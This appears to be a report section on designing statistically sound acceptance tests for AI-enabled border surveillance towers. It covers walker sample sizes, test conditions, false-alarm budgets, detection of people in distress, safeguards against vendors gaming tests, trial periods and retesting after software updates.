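CBP and the vendor would agree on a map of the ground the tower covers before signing the contract. Without a map, the vendor could blame any miss on a blind spot. CBP would also need to set a minimum coverage area, or the vendor could map only the ground that is easy to monitor.

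The delay clock starts when the walker's GPS logger enters the covered area, so the two minutes include the radar's first detection, the camera's turn, the software's decision and the data link. A person walking at three miles an hour travels about 530 feet in that time, which may be tolerable in open desert. A truck at 30 miles an hour travels a mile, so vehicles need a tighter limit.

Agents should help choose the test conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which uses a railway object detector as its example, recommends describing the conditions in which a system will operate and agreeing on them with its users before deriving the test cases. For a tower, agents might choose two lighting conditions (day and night), three types of terrain (open ground, brush and ravines) and two ground temperatures (cool and close to body temperature), which makes 12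 combinations.

In a training text for security staff, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) warned that salesmen often quote a rate of 97 percent and that such a figure is useless unless the testing criteria are well described.

### How many walkers

If a tower's true probability of detection is P, the chance that it reports n independent walkers in a row is P multiplied by itself n times, or Pⁿ. The tester wants a tower that is no better than the threshold to have only a small chance of passing by luck. If the required confidence is C, that chance must be at most 1 − C. Solving Pⁿ = 1 − C gives the number of walkers when the test allows no misses:

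n = ln(1 − C) / ln(P)

For a 90 percent threshold and 90 percent confidence, n is 2.303 / 0.105, or 21.9, so the test needs 22 walkers. Showing 95 percent detection with 95 percent confidence takes 59 walkers. A program office without a statistician can look up such numbers in Sandia National Laboratories' *Tables for Trials and Failures with PD for Designated Confidence Level* (2014).

The 22-walker test protects the buyer but often fails a good vendor's tower. A tower that detects 95 percent of walkers, comfortably above the requirement, will report all 22 only about 32 percent of the time (0.95²²), so it would fail about two tests in three.

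Everyone involved then has a reason to relax the test. The vendor believes, correctly, that the tower is good and asks for another try. The program office also believes the tower is good and finds a reason to disregard the one walker it missed. Each concession looks fair, but together they let bad towers pass. A tower with a true detection rate of 90 percent has about a 10 percent chance of passing the 22-walker test on one try, and about a 27 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries.

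A larger test that allows some misses removes much of this pressure. Leber and Pibida's tables give the test sizes. They wrote them for false alarms, but the same numbers apply to missed walkers because a miss is also a yes-or-no result.

| Walkers | Misses allowed | 90% tower passes | 95% tower passes | 98% tower passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 10% | 32% | 64% |
| 52 | 2 | 10% | 51% | 91% |
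| 78 | 4 | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 152 | 10 | 10% | 86% | Over 99% |

The buyer's risk stays at about 10 percent in every row, while the risk to a good vendor falls sharply. The table also shows that a tower must be clearly better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing, as Schmieder said of reliability in a 2012 defense test briefing. CBP should therefore set the threshold at the worst performance it can accept and tell vendors to aim higher. SBInet's program office set its thresholds at 95 percent and then had to lower them.

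The burden of proof also affects how much testing a program manager wants to do. *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, compares tests that presume a system is bad until the data show otherwise with tests that presume it is good. Suppose CBP presumes that a tower meets the 90 percent requirement and fails it only if the results would be surprising for a tower that does. With three walkers, the tower would have to miss at least two to fail, so a tower that detects only 70 percent of people would pass 78 percent of the time. The program manager then has a reason to use fewer walkers. If CBP instead presumes that the tower falls short, the tower cannot pass with three walkers even if it detects all of them, so the manager has a reason to pay for more.

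### Twelve conditions and many routes

Testing each of the 12 conditions with 22 walkers takes 264 walks. If CBP required a perfect score in every condition, a tower with a true reporting rate of 95 percent would have about a one in 760,000 chance of passing.

A better rule allows up to 19 misses in total across the same 264 walks. Passing still demonstrates an average rate of at least 90 percent with 90 percent confidence, and the 95 percent tower passes about 95 percent of the time.

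The requirement also allows no more than 5 misses in any one condition, because a tower can meet the overall limit of 19 despite a serious weakness. For example, a tower that detects 98 percent of walkers in 11 conditions but only 40 percent in the twelfth, hot ravines by day, would meet the overall limit about two-thirds of the time. It would almost never meet the per-condition limit, while a tower that detects 95 percent of walkers in every condition would exceed that limit less than 1 percent of the time. Meeting the per-condition limit does not prove 90 percent detection in each condition, which would take far more walks to show, but a tower that detects only 60 percent of walkers in one condition would fail it more than nine times in ten.

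The mix of conditions also has to stay the same from one test to the next. DOT&E describes a Navy case in which a submarine's mine-detecting sonar seemed to get worse between two tests, but only because the minefields contained different types of mine.

The formulas apply only if the walks are independent, and repeated walks on one path are not. Suppose a tower detects every walker on 70 percent of the paths through a valley and, because of the ridges, nobody on the other 30 percent. If testers send 22 people down one randomly chosen path, the tower has a 70 percent chance of a perfect score. If they send each person down a different path, the chance is about 4 in 10,000. With five walks on each path and a correlation of 0.5 between walks on the same path, 264 walks provide only as much information as 88 independent ones (264 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

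In *Developing Bayesian-based Confidence Bounds for Non-identically Distributed Observations using the Lyapunov Condition* (2016), Jacyna and Rosen of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, dealt with this problem for the acceptance test of a regional surveillance system. People could cross the region by countless routes, but testers could walk only a few. Jacyna and Rosen split the routes into segments, treated each crossing of a segment as a trial, and weighted the segments by expected traffic.

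In the invented example, the system detects 80 percent of people in 280 trials on 56 segments, but the method gives only 77 percent confidence that the true rate is above 70 percent. The confidence is this low largely because the method assumes that, before the test, any detection rate is equally likely on each segment. This pulls each segment's result, which is based on only five trials, toward 50 percent. If all 280 trials were independent tests of a single rate, the confidence would be over 99 percent. The right figure for a real tower probably lies between the two, and testing more segments with fewer trials on each would narrow the gap.

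Their example also scores identification separately from detection, as SBInet's parameters did. Operators correctly identify 202 of the 224 people detected, or 90 percent, but those 202 are only 72 percent of all 280 people. A tower contract should therefore set the required rate for detection and identification combined.

An independent tester should draw the routes at random from a map of walkable ground. Past arrests are a flawed basis for weighting the routes because they reflect where agents were looking as well as where people went.

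### Finding the hard conditions first

CBP would need to know which conditions matter before it chose the 12 to test. In *Characterization of Intrusion Detection System Performance using Design of Experiments*, Mitchiner, Snell and Griffin (2007) tested a ground radar at Sandia in two ways. Conventional testing took 150 pass-or-fail trials, produced five detection rates and did not account for vegetation or terrain.

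They then ran a designed experiment, which changes several conditions at once in a planned pattern so that analysts can separate their effects. It covered seven conditions in 16 combinations, each run three times with a walker. Vegetation height mattered most. With the radar mounted four feet up, it first detected an upright walker at roughly 1,200 to 1,400 meters in foot-high vegetation, but at 410 to 480 meters in four-foot vegetation.

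Testing sixteen combinations was enough to find the problem but not to predict performance. For a radar at 15 feet in tall vegetation and a walker starting 1,200 meters away, the team's equation gives a detection distance of about 660 meters, but the radar detected those walkers at about 1,170 and 1,180 meters. The equation treated vegetation and mounting height as separate effects, although a higher radar can look over the brush.

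CBP could use a small designed experiment during developmental testing to choose the test conditions, then use the 264 walks for the acceptance decision. Testers should run the walks in random order. If all the daylight walks come first, the operators will have had more practice by night, which will make the tower look better at night than it is. Testers should also record the distance and time of each detection, not just whether it happened, because two towers may both detect 20 of 22 walkers, one at a mile and the other at 300 yards.

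Some trials should be harder than the requirement. Operational testing aims both to certify that a system meets its requirements and to find serious deficiencies, and a 1998 National Academies panel recommended putting more emphasis on finding deficiencies. The main practical result of the disputed test at Nogales was a list of improvements, which suggests that the panel's advice is good.

### The alert budget

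Leber and Pibida suggest starting from the number of false alarms a user can handle in a shift. Suppose one agent monitors ten towers, can spare an hour of each eight-hour shift for false alarms, and needs two minutes to check each one. That allows 30 per shift and 90 a day, so the requirement sets a limit of 9 a day per tower.

Suppose 2,000 harmless things move past a tower each day, such as cattle, deer, ranch trucks and blowing brush, and the software wrongly reports 1 percent of them. That makes 20 false alarms a day. If five groups of people also pass each day and the software reports 90 percent of them, agents get an average of 4.5 true alerts. So even though the software correctly ignores 99 percent of harmless objects, about four in five of its alerts are false, and it uses more than twice the budget.

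| Error rate on harmless movements | False alarms per day | True alerts per day | Alerts that are real | Within the budget of 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 4.5 | 4% | No |
| 1% | 20 | 4.5 | 18% | No |
| 0.45% | 9 | 4.5 | 33% | Yes |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4.5 | 69% | Yes |

Across a network of 800 towers, 20 false alarms per tower per day would total 16,000 and take up 67 full shifts. At 9 per tower, they would still take up 30 shifts.

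A vendor can cut false alarms by raising the alert threshold, so testers have to measure detection and false alarms with the same software at the same setting. The contract should also require CBP's approval to change that setting later.

Testers can count missed walkers per walk, but the number of false alarms depends on how long the test runs. If a tower averages λ false alarms a day and they occur independently, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). To show with 90 percent confidence that the rate is below one a day, testers need 2.3 days without a false alarm. If the limit is 9 a day, a tower exactly at the limit would average 270 false alarms in a 30-day test, so to pass with the same confidence, a tower could produce at most 248.

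False alarms are not really independent, because a herd or a windstorm can cause dozens in an afternoon. Thirty calm days would therefore be a poor guide to the false alarm rate during the monsoon. The test has to take place where there are cattle, and it should continue until the tower has operated through a set number of windy and rainy days, even if that takes longer than a month.

### People in distress

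A person about to die of heat may be alone, lying still, and no warmer than the ground, each of which makes them harder for the tower to detect. The radar may miss someone who has stopped moving, and an infrared camera, which shows differences in temperature, may barely show a person on ground close to body temperature.

The 264 walks cover hot ground and people walking alone. Four more cases, with 22 trials each, would add 88 trials: a walker who stops and lies down in view of the tower, a person already lying still when the test begins, someone who crawls or stumbles, and a tight group that the software could mistake for cattle. Volunteers can do this in mild weather. In dangerous heat, testers should use heated mannequins, and recordings or simulation for whatever they cannot stage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems,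 calls for simulation to help test infrequent and dangerous conditions.

CBP describes the towers partly as a way to rescue people, so it should know how often they detect motionless people before it buys them, even though demanding 90 percent detection may be unrealistic for a radar that depends on movement. It could also set an easier requirement, that the tower alert an agent when the software tracks a person across open ground and the track stops there for 30 minutes. Some of these alerts would be for people resting or hiding, and they would have to fit within the alert budget.

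### From the alert to the agent

A tower's detection rate is only one part of the whole system's detection rate. For guarding nuclear sites, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) defines the probability of detection as the chance that a sensor raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that someone assesses the alarm correctly. Communication time and nuisance alarms also affect this probability.

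Suppose 100 people pass, the tower detects 90 percent of them, agents judge 95 percent of those pictures correctly, and an agent is free to respond in time to 60 percent of the people correctly identified. Agents reach about 51 people. Replacing the tower with one that detects 95 percent would raise this to about 54. Keeping enough agents on shift to respond to 80 percent would raise it to about 68.

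Testers can measure how agents respond to alerts by sending some of the walkers through during ordinary shifts, without telling the agents on duty. A supervisor has to know, because the agents are armed and the walkers may be in rough country at night. The vendor should not fail the acceptance test because a station is short of staff, so the contract's pass mark should apply only until the alert reaches an agent's phone. The Border Patrol can use the response results to judge whether more towers at that station would help at all.

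### Safeguards against an easy pass

A test with the right numbers can still go wrong in ways that earlier purchases showed.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Procedures fixed in advance | SBInet testers rewrote 72 percent of their procedures during the tests |
| Routes and recordings the vendor has never seen | Vendors rehearsed with the test materials before the 2007 radiation portal tests |
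| An independent tester | Evolv drafted the scoring criteria for its own evaluation |
| Payment held back until after a trial period | CBP gave Project 28 final acceptance despite a known camera problem |
| Known walkers during the trial period | New York's subway pilot counted finds but not misses |
| Retests after software updates | Engineers changed the radiation portals' alarm thresholds after the Nevada tests |
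| Review of every nearby death | CBP has never audited the deaths near its towers |

The written procedure should fix the number of walks, the pass mark, the alert setting and the software version. Leber and Pibida warn that a test loses its statistical guarantee if anyone changes the number of trials or the pass mark during the test. The procedure also has to define an invalid trial, such as one where the walker gets lost or the GPS logger fails. If testers may declare a trial invalid after seeing the result, they can repeat every miss, and any tower will eventually pass. Whoever decides whether a trial is valid should do so before learning whether the tower reported the walker.

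*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of 26 American, British and NATO documents, counted something as a test practice only if the source described what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. CBP's public statements about its autonomy test would not qualify, because they include no criterion.

The Pentagon's manual requires an independent test dataset that testers never share with the developer. The dataset must include unfamiliar examples as well as typical ones, and should grow over time. CBP would likewise withhold its walking routes from the vendor. If the tower fails, the vendor will reasonably ask where it missed people, because engineers need that information to fix it. Testers can share this, but should then retire those routes and draw new ones for the retest.

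The tester needs access to the training data and the trained model as well as independence. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that many methods for testing AI do not suit government purchases, because one organization develops the system and a different one tests it. A CBP tester may be unable to see the training data, and so cannot tell whether the test resembles it. The contract can require this access, as the Pentagon's manual recommends. The scale in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a simple check on the tester's own work, because it gives the top rating for real-world testing only to a plan with an appropriate sample size, a sound method and enough statistical power.

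CBP could order ten towers first and hold back 20 percent of the price, or $3.6 million at $1.8 million a tower. The contract should also give CBP the right to a repair, replacement or refund for a failure during the trial period, even after acceptance, because acceptance otherwise ends most of those rights under the standard federal clause. The next order gives the vendor a larger incentive. If CBP plans to buy 190 more towers, about $342 million depends on the trial, provided CBP waits for the results before ordering.

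### The trial period and after

The trial would put the ten towers into normal service for 90 days, including the summer storms. Two unannounced walkers a week at each tower would add about 260 walks. Agents could also look for footprints behind the towers to find other misses. If the trial score is much lower than the acceptance score, the acceptance test was probably too easy.

A trial of this length can also test reliability. Ten towers over 90 days make 900 tower-days. If the ten towers have no more than 22 serious breakdowns in total, CBP can be 90 percent confident that a tower averages at least 30 days between breakdowns. Towers that average 60 days would pass about 97 percent of the time.

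Checks should continue after the trial. *Performance Testing of Interior Detection Systems*, a Sandia workshop on protecting buildings, recommends a simple check of each sensor every day or week and a fuller test of its effectiveness every six months or every year. For a tower, an agent already nearby could walk through its field of view once a week and confirm that an alert arrives.

Software updates need a faster test. Suppose the old version recognizes 950 of 1,000 recorded people and the new one recognizes 920. Both versions process the same pictures, so testers can concentrate on those where the results differ. If the new version recognizes 10 people the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one recognized, an equally good update would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries. A version that passes could run on a few towers for two weeks, with some known walkers,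 before being installed on the rest. The Pentagon's manual also calls for testers to help make it possible to return to an earlier version and for program managers to set the criteria for retesting in advance.

An update to the radar software or the alert setting needs new walks, and so does a move to a different kind of terrain.

After every death near a tower, CBP should also save the recordings and logs at once and find out what went wrong. It would add each confirmed miss to the unseen test set, so that later versions are tested on the conditions in which people have died.

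### The objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. If each of the 352 planned walks takes two people four hours, at $100 an hour, the walks cost about $280,000. Even if planning, equipment and analysis make the program ten times as expensive, it would cost less than 1 percent of Anduril's $363 million order. These are rough guesses, and there is little published data to check them. IDA, a research center that advises the Pentagon, found only minimal progress since 1994 in making the cost of testing visible. Simulation can save some fieldwork, and MITRE has developed tools for CBP's surveillance systems that link an algorithm's accuracy to the effectiveness of the whole system, according to MITRE's *Evaluating Detection and Estimation Capabilities of Magnetometer-Based Vehicle Sensors*. But simulating a tower's performance in a ravine is useful only if someone has first measured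 it in a real ravine.

An agency that cannot afford the full test should run a smaller one and state the lower confidence. If the tower detects all twelve walkers in a test, the agency can claim a detection rate of at least 90 percent with only 72 percent confidence, which is still much better evidence than a count of arrests.

Delay is a more serious objection. The 30-day false alarm count and the 90-day trial add up to four months, and Anduril has been building more than 15 extended-range towers a month. Waiting would hold back about 60 towers, and people would go unseen where those towers would have stood. But the ten trial towers would be working the whole time, and a fault is far cheaper to fix in ten towers than in 200. CBP can shorten the wait by starting tests earlier. The National Research Council's *Acceptance and Testing* (2010) criticized judging an information system by one final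 test against an approved requirements document, because users' needs may have changed by then.

One objection to the test is that government walkers do not behave like smugglers. Sandia advises testing with people who have the abilities and equipment of the expected intruder, so some walkers should carry blankets, send decoys ahead or shine lasers at the camera. Even so, they will not be as motivated or inventive as people whose income depends on getting through. The measured detection rate may therefore be too high for smugglers' groups, though it could be about right for a lost family.

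The difficulty of testing AI is a poor reason not to count walkers, because the count is valid whatever kind of software made the decision. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force could not yet test AI as rigorously as its conventional weapons and, according to Federal News Network, considered the problem common across federal agencies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging. These limits are a good reason for caution about predicting performance in conditions that nobody has tested.

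### What a test before fielding cannot show

The test will usually miss rare failures. If a fault makes the tower miss one person in 10,000, the 352 walks have only about a 3.5 percent chance of including a miss, and testers would need about 23,000 walks for a 90 percent chance. If 200,000 people passed the towers in a year, the fault would cause the towers to miss about 20 of them. Testing ten towers also cannot reveal a fault that appears only when hundreds of towers send data at once.

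The test also cannot show how crossers will adapt, such as by going around the towers or using disguises that work. A tower that scores 95 percent in the spring could report a much smaller share of crossers a year later with the same hardware and software. The mix of crossers may also change, from single adults who avoid agents to families who look for them, and a classifier may do better with one group than the other.

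Four months of testing also cannot show whether CBP will keep paying for spare parts in the eighth year, or whether a station will have enough agents on shift. CBP would have to keep measuring both for as long as the towers stand. Every season, it can compare footprints with alerts at a sample of sites, including some beyond the towers' range, where people avoiding the towers are likely to walk.
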